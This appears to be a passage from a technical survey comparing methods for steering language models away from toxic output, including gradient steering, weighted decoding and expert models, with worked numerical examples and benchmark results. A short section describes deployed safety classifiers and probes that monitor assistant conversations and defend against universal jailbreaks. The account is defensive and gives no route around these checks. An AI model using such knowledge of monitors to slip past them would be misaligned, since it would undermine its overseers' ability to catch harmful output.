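Edits to the last hidden layer affect the next word almost directly. An edit further down passes through the remaining layers first, which gives the model a chance to work out its consequences, but also makes them harder to predict. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, call their method for such edits K-Steering. It trains a small classifier, with two hidden layers of 256 units, to recognise several styles at once from the hidden state of a text's final token. During generation it changes the hidden states at every position:

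a ← a − α · ∇L(a)

The loss L is the classifier's average logit for the styles to avoid, minus its average logit for the styles to encourage. The software can repeat the step, reducing α each time.

Many simpler steering methods add one fixed vector to every hidden state, usually the difference between the average states of two kinds of text. K-Steering computes a new direction for each state, because the gradient of a non-linear classifier depends on the state at which it is computed. This could help reduce toxicity, since a slur and a polite threat may need different corrections.

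K-Steering also has a one-step version for removing a style. It takes the gradient v of the unwanted logit and reflects the hidden state across the plane at right angles to it:

a ← a − 2 · (a·v / v·v) · v

With the made-up classifier that computes 2a − b, v is (2, −1). The reflection moves the state (1, 0.5) to (−0.2, 1.1), which changes the classifier's output from 1.5 to −1.5 and the toxicity score from 0.82 to 0.18. It also turns negative outputs positive, so it makes sense only for text that has the unwanted style.

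Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on six conversational tones and ten debating styles, with three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. It did better than averaged fixed vectors according to a second classifier, which scored hidden states from the model's last layer. The evidence from the text itself is weaker. When they picked the 15 cases where the second classifier found the largest differences, a language model that judged the text agreed with the classifier in 10. Coin tosses would agree in at least 10 of 15 cases about 15% of the time.

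### A subspace computed once

All the methods so far compute gradients while the model is writing. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, compute theirs beforehand and reuse the result for every text:

1. A language model continues 2,000 prompts that score above 0.5 for toxicity.
2. A toxicity classifier scores each continuation, and scores it again with each token removed in turn. If removing a token lowers the score enough, the software labels that token as toxic.
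3. For each toxic token, the software computes the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the last hidden state, and scales it to a length of 1.
4. A singular value decomposition finds the few directions that these gradients have most in common. Together they span the "toxic subspace".

During generation, the software removes part of each hidden state h that lies in the subspace:

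h ← h − β · Ph

The matrix P projects onto the subspace, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. This takes one small matrix calculation per token.

Here the classifier only chooses the tokens, and the gradient comes from the language model. The gradient is the toxic word's output vector minus the probability-weighted average of all words' output vectors. In the worked example, the gradient for "idiot" points along (1, −1). Removing the component in that direction from the hidden state (1, 0.5) gives (0.75, 0.75), and the probability of "idiot" falls from 0.51 to 0.33.

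However, projection removes the component whichever way it points. If the hidden state had been (0.5, 1), the model would have favoured "friend" and given "idiot" a probability of only 0.19. Projection again gives (0.75, 0.75), which raises the probability of "idiot" to 0.33. How often this happens in a real model depends on its hidden states, but a method that follows a toxicity classifier's gradient would not have this problem. In Singh and colleagues' tests, projection still lowered Mistral-7B's average toxicity score by 38%.

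### The prompt's embeddings

A developer can estimate a gradient even if the toxicity scorer only accepts text and returns a number. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) do this by making small random changes to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and observing how the score of the continuation changes. Their method, TIDE, edits only these embeddings and does not modify the language model's hidden layers.

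Let Φ(X) be the toxicity score of the text that the model writes after the prompt. TIDE draws N random matrices U₁ to U_N of the same shape as X, generates a continuation for each perturbed prompt, and computes

g = (1/N) · Σᵢ [Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)] / μ · Uᵢ

Here μ sets the size of the perturbations. Suppose the original prompt leads to a score of 0.8, one perturbation leads to 0.6 and another to 0.9. A step against g then moves the prompt towards the first perturbation and half as strongly away from the second.

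This also avoids the problem that text changes in discrete steps. The average score over many random changes varies gradually, and TIDE estimates the slope of this average.

TIDE has three safeguards against over-editing:

- It divides g by its length, so the update is X ← X − η · g/‖g‖ and every step has length η.
- It measures the cosine similarity between the edited and original embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. If this falls below a limit κ, the software moves the embeddings back to the limit.
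- It stops as soon as a continuation scores below 0.5, and after ten steps in any case.

TIDE's edits to the prompt are so small that the nearest real words are still the original ones, so MuCoLa's projection would undo the edits completely. TIDE can keep them because it changes only the input, and the language model still writes its continuation in real words.

Saglam and Kalogerias found that very few perturbations were enough (N = 16 for Llama 3.1-8B). This is surprising because the model's embeddings have 4,096 numbers per token, so a ten-token prompt has 40,960. By a rough calculation, an estimate from 16 random directions would put only about 2% of each step's length along the true gradient. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that detoxification doesn't need an exact direction.

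Another explanation is that much of the effect comes from the stopping rule. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.1, at which the model writes nearly the same text every time. But any change to the prompt, even a random one, produces a new draft, and TIDE keeps the first one that passes the scorer. Comparing TIDE with random steps under the same stopping rule would show how much the gradient contributes. At higher temperatures the score also varies by chance, so TIDE needs several continuations per perturbation.

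TIDE lowered toxicity on all four models in the study, but it is slow. Each step requires N + 1 continuations, or 17 when N is 16. With the continuations run in parallel, the optimisation took up to about 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for a method that adjusts word probabilities with a reward model.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with random noise in every position and refines the whole text over many steps. Like MuCoLa, it can change early words in response to later ones. In image generation, where diffusion models became popular, steering is a matter of adding the classifier's gradient to the model's own at each step:

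∇ log p(z|y) = ∇ log p(z) + γ · ∇ log p(y|z)

Here z is the unfinished image, y is the desired property and γ sets the strength. With text, z is made of discrete tokens, so the gradient with respect to z does not exist.

Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, avoid using a gradient by scoring substitutions. For each position, their software tries every token in the vocabulary, runs the classifier on the resulting text, and multiplies the token's probability by the classifier's score raised to the power γ. For a 20-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this would require a million classifier runs at every step.

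A gradient makes the calculation affordable. The software represents each token as a list of zeros with a single 1, and treats these as ordinary numbers that could take values in between. One backward pass then gives an estimate for every possible substitution:

log p(y|z′) ≈ log p(y|z) + (z′ − z) · ∇ log p(y|z)

The estimate is rough, because replacing a word is a large change.

Many diffusion models start from blanks and fill them in gradually. Once the model has filled in a word, that word stays fixed, so guidance cannot correct it later. Schiff and colleagues therefore prefer models that start from random tokens and can replace any of them repeatedly. They tested their guidance on DNA sequences, molecules and images, not on toxicity.

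*Don't Let It Fade* (Kim and Do, 2025) uses models that represent each position as a set of scores over the whole vocabulary. These scores are continuous, so the classifier's gradient can change them directly. But the next refinement step often reverses the change, which Kim and Do call update-forgetting. In one of their examples, guidance towards positive sentiment produced "clean", and the model later replaced it with "dirty". They found that the classifier's confidence fell by 3–4% on average between one guided edit and the next, and often by more than 10% when most of the five words with the most influence on the classifier had changed.

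Their remedy gives each word its own noise level. The model leaves words with little noise mostly as they are and rewrites words with a lot of noise. At overall level t, word i gets

tᵢ = s · t + (1 − s) · (1 − gᵢ) · t

where gᵢ is the size of the classifier's gradient for that word, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s is 0.6 in their experiments. At a level of 100, the word with the largest gradient gets 60 and the word with the smallest gets 100. The words that guidance affected most are therefore the most likely to survive. With this rule, 94.7% of texts had the intended sentiment, compared with 71.1% for an earlier model of the same type. For detoxification, however, Kim and Do used a simpler rule that gives earlier words less noise. Their toxicity results are therefore no evidence for the gradient-based one.

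### Does a direction that predicts toxicity also control it?

Changing the hidden states can lower the classifier's toxicity score without changing the text, although steering assumes that it will change both. The classifier learns only to predict a label from those states. In the worked example, subtracting 1.5 from both numbers in the hidden state (1, 0.5) lowers the toxicity score from 0.82 to 0.50. But the logits of all three words fall by the same amount, so the model is exactly as likely to write "idiot" as before.

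The gradient points partly in this direction. A step of (−2, 1) lowers the classifier's output by 5, but 0.5 of that comes from a component that has no effect on the words. A real hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so this share could be much larger.

How exposed a method is to this problem depends on what its steering signal measures:

| Method | What it edits | What the steering signal measures |
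|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Key-value history | Classifier's score with a blend of likely next words |
| MuCoLa | Embeddings of the draft | Classifier's score for the draft |
| RE-Control, Pref-CTRL | Last hidden state | Value function's score for the edited state |
| K-Steering | A hidden layer | Classifier's score for the edited state |
| TIDE | Embeddings of the prompt | Scorer's rating of finished continuations |

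RE-Control, Pref-CTRL and K-Steering are the most at risk of fooling the classifier, because they can improve the score by changing the hidden state without changing the text. In the other methods, the score depends on the words, so an edit can affect it only by changing them, though the new words may still fool the classifier.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found it much easier to predict whether a model would answer correctly than to make it do so. Kirin trained probes, which are small classifiers on hidden states, to make this prediction for a 2.6-billion-parameter model. Early in the reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, a probe ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 76% of the time. Kirin then tried to raise the model's accuracy by adding directions to its hidden states, using seven methods to choose them. These included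 a probe's weights, the gradient of a probe's score, the difference between the average states of successful and unsuccessful answers, and three trained adapters. The edits changed the model's answers, but none of the seven methods consistently made them more accurate. One adapter had increased the reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

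These tests were small and used a single model, and the directions came from older probes than the one with the 76% result. Correctness is probably also harder to steer than toxicity. Much of what Kirin's probes detected may have been the difficulty of the question, and editing a hidden state doesn't make a question easier. Toxicity depends much more directly on word choice than correctness does.

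In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on toxicity itself by comparing two ways of choosing which attention heads to edit. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens, and a model has hundreds of them. The standard approach trains a probe on each head's output and picks the heads whose probes detect toxicity most accurately. CausalDetox instead picks heads by estimating a measure of their causal effect called the probability of necessity and sufficiency. This is the probability that an output would be toxic with a given feature of the model and would not be toxic without it.

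Both versions then edit the chosen heads in the same way, shifting each head's output by a multiple of the average difference between its outputs for non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences. This difference is a fixed vector rather than a classifier's gradient, so the experiment only tests where to intervene.

Heads chosen by causal effect gave lower toxicity scores than heads chosen by probe accuracy in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. The average score was 0.293 without steering, 0.246 with heads chosen by probe accuracy and 0.220 with heads chosen by causal effect, so choosing by probe accuracy achieved about two thirds of the larger reduction. The differences between the two methods ranged from 0.01 to 0.05, and in several cases were no larger than the variation between runs.

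Two people rated 60 texts without knowing which method had produced them. Average toxicity was 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with heads chosen by probe accuracy and 0.184 with heads chosen by causal effect. The last two figures differ by about one text in 60, so the check was too small to show which way of choosing heads works better.

The causal effects are also estimated from observed data, not measured by changing a head. The estimates rely on the assumption that a second network can capture everything that influences both the head and the toxicity of the text, such as the text's topic. Wang and colleagues therefore do not claim to have fully identified the causes of toxic output.

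## Using the classifier's score without its gradient

Software can use a toxicity score without its gradient, and so without a backward pass through the language model. It can score several finished texts and keep the least toxic, or score each candidate for the next word and make the harmless ones more likely. Both methods are meant to approximate PPLM's target, p(x|a).

### Choosing among finished drafts

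In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n drafts independently and the software keeps the one that the classifier rates least toxic. If each draft is toxic with probability q, all n are toxic with probability qⁿ. The engineered prompts in the PPLM study produced toxic text 64% of the time. At that rate, ten drafts would all be toxic only about 1% of the time. At a rate of 95%, they would all be toxic about 60% of the time, and selection could only return the least toxic of them.

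Selection also keeps the output close to what the model would normally write. A given text has only n chances to appear among the drafts, so selection can make it at most n times as likely. Gradient steps have no such limit, so PPLM needs its KL penalty and fusion.

How well selection works depends on the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues tested selection without steering in their sentiment experiment, where choosing among ten drafts raised the share of texts with the intended sentiment from 19.3% to 41.5%. If every draft had the same independent chance of success, a perfect classifier would have raised it to about 88%. Selection alone still did slightly better than the gradient alone, and its texts were much more fluent (3.65 out of 5, against 2.79).

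Gradient steering controlled topic far better than selection did. Human raters judged 46.9% of gradient-steered texts to be on topic, compared with 15.8% of selected texts and 11.1% of unsteered ones. Dathathri and colleagues explain the difference by how often the original model produces what the developer wants. GPT-2 quite often writes a negative sentence by chance, but it seldom writes about space travel. Toxicity is more like sentiment, since most drafts are harmless and there is usually an acceptable one to select.

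Generating n drafts takes n times the computation of generating one. A chatbot can generate them in parallel, but it can't show the first word of its answer until it has finished and scored all of them.

### Reweighting the candidates for the next word

Weighted decoding applies the classifier before each word instead of after the whole text. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the classifier's score for the text with that candidate added:

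p_new(token) ∝ p(token) · p(non-toxic | prefix, token)^β

The exponent β sets the strength. In the earlier example, the model gave "idiot", "man" and "friend" probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Suppose the classifier gives the three resulting texts non-toxic scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. The new probabilities, calculated from unrounded values, are:

| Word | Original | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
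| "idiot" | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
| "man" | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| "friend" | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

At β = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and it gives exactly the right distribution if the score is the true probability that the finished text will be non-toxic. A larger β gives the score more weight than Bayes' rule justifies. Fluency can fall rapidly once the strength of such reweighting passes a certain threshold, according to *DeStein* (2024), which edits hidden states instead.

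Only the relative scores matter. If all three words scored 0.1, the probabilities would not change, and the model would write "idiot" half the time. Weighted decoding therefore works best when the classifier flags likely toxicity while harmless continuations are still available.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a direct implementation would run the classifier 50,000 times for every token it generates. To reduce this work, FUDGE, RAD and SASA score only the most likely candidates. GeDi and DExperts instead use small language models that score the whole vocabulary in one or two passes.

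### Scoring only the likeliest words

FUDGE's main idea is to train the classifier on unfinished text. Yang and Klein turn every prefix of each training text into an example and give it the label of the complete text. If a toxic comment begins "You are such an", those four words become an example labelled toxic. Unlike PPLM's classifier, FUDGE's learns to predict the label of the complete text from its beginning. At each step, FUDGE scores the 200 most likely tokens and multiplies the probabilities as above, with β = 1.

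FUDGE's classifier takes tokens rather than hidden states as input, so a developer can reuse it with any language model that divides text into the same tokens. FUDGE can also control several roughly independent properties at once by adding the log-probabilities from several classifiers. Under Bayes' rule, a toxicity classifier should estimate the probability that the language model being steered will go on to write something toxic, but one trained on web comments estimates how likely the commenters were to do so. For their poetry and topic tests, Yang and Klein avoided this mismatch by training their classifiers on 10 million texts written by GPT-2.

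Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, also train on prefixes. Their method, RAD, uses a reward model, a small GPT-2 that they fine-tuned on 2 million comments to predict toxicity. The training loss counts an error on a prefix of t tokens t times, so the model can be vague about the first few words but should be accurate near the end. RAD then adds the reward ρ, between 0 and 1, to the logits z of the k likeliest tokens:

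softmax(z + β · ρ)

RAD multiplies each probability by exp(βρ) instead of by a power of the score, so β has a different meaning from before. In the example, β = 1 would only lower the probability of "idiot" from 0.51 to 0.34, while β = 10 would lower it to below 0.001.

RAD's reward model processes text from left to right, so adding a word does not change its calculations for the earlier words, and the software can store and reuse them. Scoring 20 candidates at each of 20 steps then means processing 400 tokens, compared with 4,200 for a model that reprocesses the whole continuation each time.

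SASA does without a separate scoring model. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, take the language model's own embedding of a text, the hidden state at its last token, and separate toxic from non-toxic texts with a flat boundary. They assume that the embeddings of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, with averages μ₁ (non-toxic) and μ₂ (toxic) and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes the clouds' shape. The boundary then follows from a formula, with no training by gradient descent:

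w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

For each candidate token, SASA computes the embedding g of the text with that token added. The margin is the signed distance of g from the boundary, w · (g − b)/‖w‖, which is positive on the non-toxic side. A softmax converts the candidates' margins into weights that sum to 1, and SASA adds β times each candidate's weight to its logit.

The boundary depends on what counts as toxic in the training data. Ko and colleagues put a comment in the non-toxic class only if its toxicity label was exactly 0. That left about 1.4 million non-toxic comments and 600,000 toxic ones. Most annotators would presumably have found many of the toxic comments acceptable. SASA may therefore steer away from mildly rude or contentious text as well as abuse.

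### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

An ordinary classifier has to read a candidate word before it can score it. A language model predicts all possible next words in one pass, and Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, use this to build a much faster classifier. They train a language model to write in two modes, depending on a code at the start of the text. In this case the codes would stand for toxic and non-toxic. GeDi runs the model in both modes on the same text and applies Bayes' rule to the probabilities:

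p(c | x₁…xₜ) = p(c) · p(x₁…xₜ | c) / Σ p(c′) · p(x₁…xₜ | c′)

Suppose the text so far is equally likely in toxic and non-toxic mode. If "idiot" has a probability of 0.09 in toxic mode and 0.01 in non-toxic mode, its non-toxic score is its non-toxic probability divided by the sum of the two, 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 0.1. Two passes through the model, one in each mode, give this score for every word in the vocabulary. Krause and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10,000 times less computation than running a classifier on each candidate separately.

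The comparison also cancels out whatever the two modes have in common. Training a model on film reviews makes words like "cinematic" more likely in both modes, so these words get no advantage over other neutral ones.

GeDi raises the score to a power ω greater than 1 and multiplies it by the main model's probability. It also removes some of the lowest-scoring words. In practice, it raises each mode's probability for the text to the power α/t, where t is the text's length and α is a learned number. Krause and colleagues found that this works better for texts of varying length, but it weakens the evidence from any one word. If α were 1, "idiot" as the tenth word of an otherwise neutral text would score 0.45 instead of 0.1. A large ω partly offsets this.

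Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two separate models. The expert is a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on non-toxic comments, and the anti-expert is a copy fine-tuned on toxic ones. DExperts adds the expert's logits z⁺ to those of the main model and subtracts the anti-expert's logits z⁻:

softmax(z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻))

This is the same as multiplying each probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α. Liu and colleagues use α = 2. Training the anti-expert on only about 650 toxic comments, which took three minutes on one graphics processor, was enough to reduce toxicity substantially.

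DExperts and GeDi are similar, but they treat harmless words differently. With the same numbers as before, the ratio p⁺/p⁻ for "idiot" is 1/9, close to its GeDi score of 0.1. For "friend", with the figures reversed, the GeDi score is 0.9 but the ratio is 9, because a ratio, unlike a probability, has no upper limit. In the three-word example, DExperts with α = 2 would raise the probability of "friend" to 0.90 and leave "man" at 0.10, although "man" is hardly offensive.

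GeDi's effect also depends on the text so far. If that text is clearly non-toxic, nearly every ordinary word gets a score close to 1, so GeDi barely changes the language model's probabilities. DExperts applies the ratio at full strength regardless of the earlier text.

### Access and cost compared with gradient steering

| Method | Access to the language model | Work per token besides the model's own pass | Candidates for the next word |
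|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Finished texts | n − 1 further drafts | Any word |
| FUDGE | Next-token probabilities | Small classifier on 200 candidates | 200 likeliest |
| RAD | Next-token probabilities | Reward model on k candidates | k likeliest |
| SASA | Probabilities and last hidden states | Embedding of each candidate text | Likeliest words |
| GeDi | Next-token probabilities | Two passes through a smaller model | Whole vocabulary, less the words it filters out |
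| DExperts | Next-token probabilities | One pass each through two models | Likeliest words |
| PPLM | Weights and hidden states | About 21 forward and 10 backward passes | 10 likeliest after the edits |

Only PPLM needs a backward pass through the language model. DExperts can work with limited access to the model. Liu and colleagues used it to steer a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. When an interface returns only text, as many commercial ones do, best-of-n is the only method in the table that still works.

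PPLM is also by far the slowest method. Krause and colleagues timed generation with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters. It took 0.060 seconds per token without steering, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. In the time PPLM takes to write one text, the unsteered model could write about 50 drafts. A fair test of the gradient would therefore compare it with using the classifier's score to choose among that many drafts.

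Deng and Raffel estimate that PPLM takes only 4 times as much computation as ordinary generation. They calculated this figure instead of timing it, and it seems closer to what one update per token would take than the ten in PPLM's detoxification settings. Their calculation is more useful for showing how the extra computation changes with model size. On GPT-2 Large, GeDi takes 1.9 times as much computation as ordinary generation, DExperts 3.0 times and RAD 3.4 times. On LLaMA 65B, these three methods add only 1% to 3%, because their helper models stay small while the main model grows. PPLM still takes 4 times as much, since each of its updates runs through the main model.

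In Ko and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Large, SASA increased the running time from 2.1 to 2.9 hours, and RAD increased it to 5.5 hours. They ran RAD without the stored calculations that are its main advantage, so the comparison is weak evidence of which would be faster in use.

### Rare words and confident predictions

Weighted decoding can multiply the probability of an unlikely word by only a limited factor. At β = 1, that factor is at most 1 divided by the average non-toxic score, with each word's score weighted by its original probability. The average is 0.43 in the three-word example, so no word could become more than 2.3 times as likely. A polite word with a probability of one in 10,000 would remain very rare. FUDGE, RAD, SASA and DExperts also exclude words outside the original model's most likely candidates, whatever their score.

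PPLM has no such limit. It picks its ten candidates after editing the hidden states, so a word that started far down the list can reach the top. This can help or hurt, depending on the word. Liu and colleagues discard unlikely words before adjusting the probabilities because the tail of a language model's distribution is unreliable, and a large adjustment could bring back nonsense. Under Bayes' rule, a word that is rare among the model's non-toxic texts should stay rare.

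A sharply peaked distribution is a more serious problem. Language models sometimes give almost all the probability to one word, and developers can cause this by lowering the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, the original probabilities in the example become 0.993 for "idiot", 0.007 for "man" and 0.00005 for "friend". Reweighting these with β = 1 still leaves "idiot" at 0.95. β would have to exceed 2.6 to make "man" more likely than "idiot".

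The order of the two operations matters a lot. If the software reweights first and applies the temperature second, "man" gets 92% and "idiot" gets almost nothing.

Saglam and Kalogerias encountered this problem when they compared their method, TIDE, with others at a temperature of 0.1. On difficult prompts, SASA and DExperts hardly reduced GPT-2's toxicity, while GeDi and RAD cut it by about half or more. Saglam and Kalogerias say SASA failed because its adjustments were too small to overcome the peaked distribution. SASA's formula may help explain why RAD did better. The bonuses SASA adds to the logits sum to β over all candidates, so each is small when many candidates have similar margins, whereas RAD can give every candidate a bonus of up to β.

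They did not test PPLM. Its blend of next words would be almost entirely one word, so small edits would barely change it and the gradient would be tiny. But PPLM takes a full step however small the gradient is. In the earlier worked example, one gradient step followed by a temperature of 0.1 would give "friend" a probability of 82%. A real model that is almost certain of an insult would probably need several steps.

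### Does reweighting miss related words?

Dathathri and colleagues argue that changing hidden states is better than reweighting because it changes what the text is about. When they steered GPT-2 towards a list of science words, one sample contained "question" and "philosophers" before it reached the first listed word, "laws". Reweighting would have made only the listed words more likely. Raters judged 47.8% of PPLM's texts to be on topic, against 35.7% for weighted decoding. For sentiment, the figures were 61.1% and 18.9%. PPLM's texts in these comparisons had also been selected from several drafts, so the gradient accounts for only part of the difference.

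FUDGE was partly a reply to this argument. Yang and Klein agree that simple reweighting does badly, but they attribute this to the signal it uses. Their classifier predicts whether a listed word will appear later in the text, so it also favours words that lead up to one. When steered towards the topic of space, FUDGE wrote about a "mysterious ship" that would land on Earth; "Earth" was on the list, but "ship" was not. Raters found 74% of FUDGE's texts on topic, compared with 45% for PPLM without selection, and rated the two about equally fluent. In a separate comparison, a simple version of weighted decoding that raised the probability of the listed words reached 49%, but its fluency was only 2.50 out of 5.

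This is good evidence that reweighting can bring in related words if the classifier looks ahead. Yang and Klein did not test toxicity, so it does not settle which approach is better for that task. The original argument is also weaker for toxicity, because a developer who wants to avoid abuse mainly needs to keep certain words out rather than bring new ones in, as text about science requires. Related words still matter when a sentence has to be steered away from an insult early, which again depends on how well the classifier looks ahead.

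### What deployed assistants use

Companies that run AI assistants describe other tools, some of which they use before and during training. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 documentation (2026) that it uses safety classifiers to keep harmful material out of the training data. For GPT-5, it introduced "safe-completions", a form of training that rewards helpful answers within the limits of its safety policy and focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on whether the user's intentions are good. OpenAI's tests for disallowed content include hateful content.

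Separate classifiers then monitor the conversation. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* lists hate speech as a possible harm and detection models as one of the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that these classifiers are versions of its assistant, Claude, prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations. Several can run at once.

One response to a detected violation is "response steering", which Anthropic describes as adjusting how Claude interprets and answers certain prompts. A secondary account, C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, mentions changing Claude's instructions mid-conversation. Response steering does not appear to involve gradients.

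The most detailed public descriptions concern weapons rather than toxicity. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents a defence against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training on a wide range of questions. Its output classifier reassesses the answer so far after every token and can stop it midway. An updated version increased refusals by 0.38% and required moderately more computation.

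A later version, described in Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, is closer to PPLM's design. It uses probes that take as input the hidden states Claude has already computed, so they need very little extra compute. A developer could in principle compute a gradient from such a probe, as PPLM does from its classifier, but Anthropic describes using the probes to detect harmful exchanges, not to edit the hidden states.

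Neither company mentions gradient steering in these descriptions, and there seems to be no public account of a deployed assistant that uses it. Providers keep many details private, so some may use it without saying so. One likely reason to avoid it is the extra computation. A classifier that blocks the occasional bad answer adds little computation to the good ones, whereas PPLM runs backward passes for every token of every answer.

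## Benchmark experiments scored by software

PPLM makes text many times slower to generate, so a developer needs evidence that it removes more toxicity than faster methods do. Most of that evidence comes from experiments in which a toxicity classifier, rather than human readers, scores the text. Researchers give a language model a fixed set of prompts, with and without steering, and compare the scores of its continuations. One experiment can cover millions of texts, enough to measure even small differences between methods. However, each experiment measures only a change in one classifier's scores, and people who read the texts might see no improvement.

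### The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts

Most of these experiments take their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. To build it, Gehman and colleagues collected sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective API. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, because a random sample would have contained few toxic ones. They removed text that was not in English, cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt.

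The dataset has 77,272 non-toxic prompts and 21,744 toxic ones. The researchers labeled about 1,200 prompts "challenging" because all five unsteered models in the 2020 study wrote at least one continuation to each that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity. Some later studies use only this subset. Since the whole dataset contains far more toxicity than ordinary web text, developers can use results on it to rank methods but not to estimate how often users would see something toxic.

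### The 2020 comparison

Gehman and colleagues tested PPLM and four other ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. The table gives the toxicity probability, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic text:

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Non-toxic label before the prompt | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Blocklist | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Vocabulary shift | 0.39 | 0.80 |
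| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The label method first trains GPT-2 on documents marked as toxic or non-toxic. The blocklist sets the probability of listed swear words and slurs to zero, and the vocabulary shift raises the logits of words typical of non-toxic text. Further training uses about 150,000 web documents with very low Perspective toxicity scores.

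PPLM has the lowest figure in both columns. Further training comes second, even though Perspective was used both to select its training documents and to score its output, while PPLM used a separate classifier. The blocklist hardly helped, so GPT-2 can evidently write text that Perspective scores as toxic without the listed words, and steering has to do more than block them.

To check that methods other than PPLM and the blocklist had not damaged GPT-2, the researchers measured how well the altered models predicted existing web text. Perplexity rose from 18.0 to at most 19.0. Because this test didn't include PPLM, the study doesn't establish how fluent PPLM's text is.

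In the 2020 study, PPLM took 14 seconds per text, 70 times as long as the 0.2 seconds for unsteered GPT-2. It took 52 times as long in Krause and colleagues' timings and 270 times as long in those of Liu and colleagues, who measured 25.4 seconds for PPLM and 0.094 for unsteered GPT-2 Large. Differences in model size, hardware and batching probably explain much of this spread. In the 2020 study, for example, PPLM steered a GPT-2 model almost three times the size of the unsteered one. On Liu and colleagues' hardware, GeDi took 0.28 seconds per text and DExperts took between 0.19 and 0.33, depending on the size of its helper models.

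### Ten continuations instead of 25

Because PPLM was slow, Gehman and colleagues ran it on only 10,000 prompts, with 10 continuations each. They ran the other methods on the full dataset, with 25 continuations per prompt. At 14 seconds per text, the reduced test amounts to about 16 days of computation, and the full test would have taken over a year on the same hardware.

Using fewer prompts makes an estimate less precise, but using fewer continuations makes it systematically lower. If a prompt leads to toxic text with probability q on each attempt, the probability of at least one toxic text in k attempts is

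1 − (1 − q)^k

How far PPLM's 0.17 would rise over 25 continuations depends on how the risk is spread across the prompts:

- If 17% of the prompts always led to toxic text and the others never did, it would stay at 0.17.
- If all prompts were equally risky, (1 − q)^10 would be 0.83, which makes q about 1.8%. Over 25 continuations the toxicity probability would be 1 − 0.83^2.5, or 0.37.
- If a tenth of the prompts always led to toxic text and the others shared the remaining risk equally, it would be about 0.26.

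Equal risk gives the highest possible figure, so the true figure is between 0.17 and 0.37. For toxic prompts, the same calculation starts from 0.49 and gives a range of 0.49 to 0.81.

Even at the top of both ranges, PPLM scores better than unsteered GPT-2, with 0.37 against 0.48 on non-toxic prompts and 0.81 against 0.88 on toxic ones. Its lead over further training is much less certain, because further training scored 0.23 on non-toxic prompts, below PPLM's 0.26 in the mixed case. On toxic prompts, PPLM at its worst would do no better than the blocklist.

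PPLM's use of a larger GPT-2 model probably had little effect on the result, since the researchers found similar toxicity in both sizes. The sampling rule may matter more. PPLM drew each token from the ten most probable, while the other methods drew from the smallest set of tokens that together held 90% of the probability. That set can contain hundreds of tokens when the probability is spread widely. Restricting the choice to ten might lower toxicity without any gradient, but the researchers did not test unsteered GPT-2 under that rule.

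### A second test of PPLM

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021 with GPT-2 Large and 10,000 non-toxic prompts. They gave PPLM the same number of continuations as the other methods (25) and the same 90% sampling rule, though they could afford only 1,000 prompts for it. Kumar and colleagues later tested MuCoLa and FUDGE in the same way. In both studies, Perspective scored toxicity, and GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, supplied the perplexity of the generated text:

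| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| FUDGE | 0.437 | 0.371 | 13.0 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, large helper models | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |
| DExperts, small helper models | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 |
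| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 0.088 | 29.9 |

PPLM made the text less fluent and hardly less toxic. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone could shift its toxicity probability by about three percentage points either way. The result is therefore consistent with a small benefit or none, but not with a reduction as large as the one in 2020.

The number of continuations can't explain the gap between the two studies, because it could raise the 2020 figure only to 0.37. A change in Perspective's scores between the tests probably doesn't explain it either, since the unsteered models scored similarly in both years (0.48 and 0.52).

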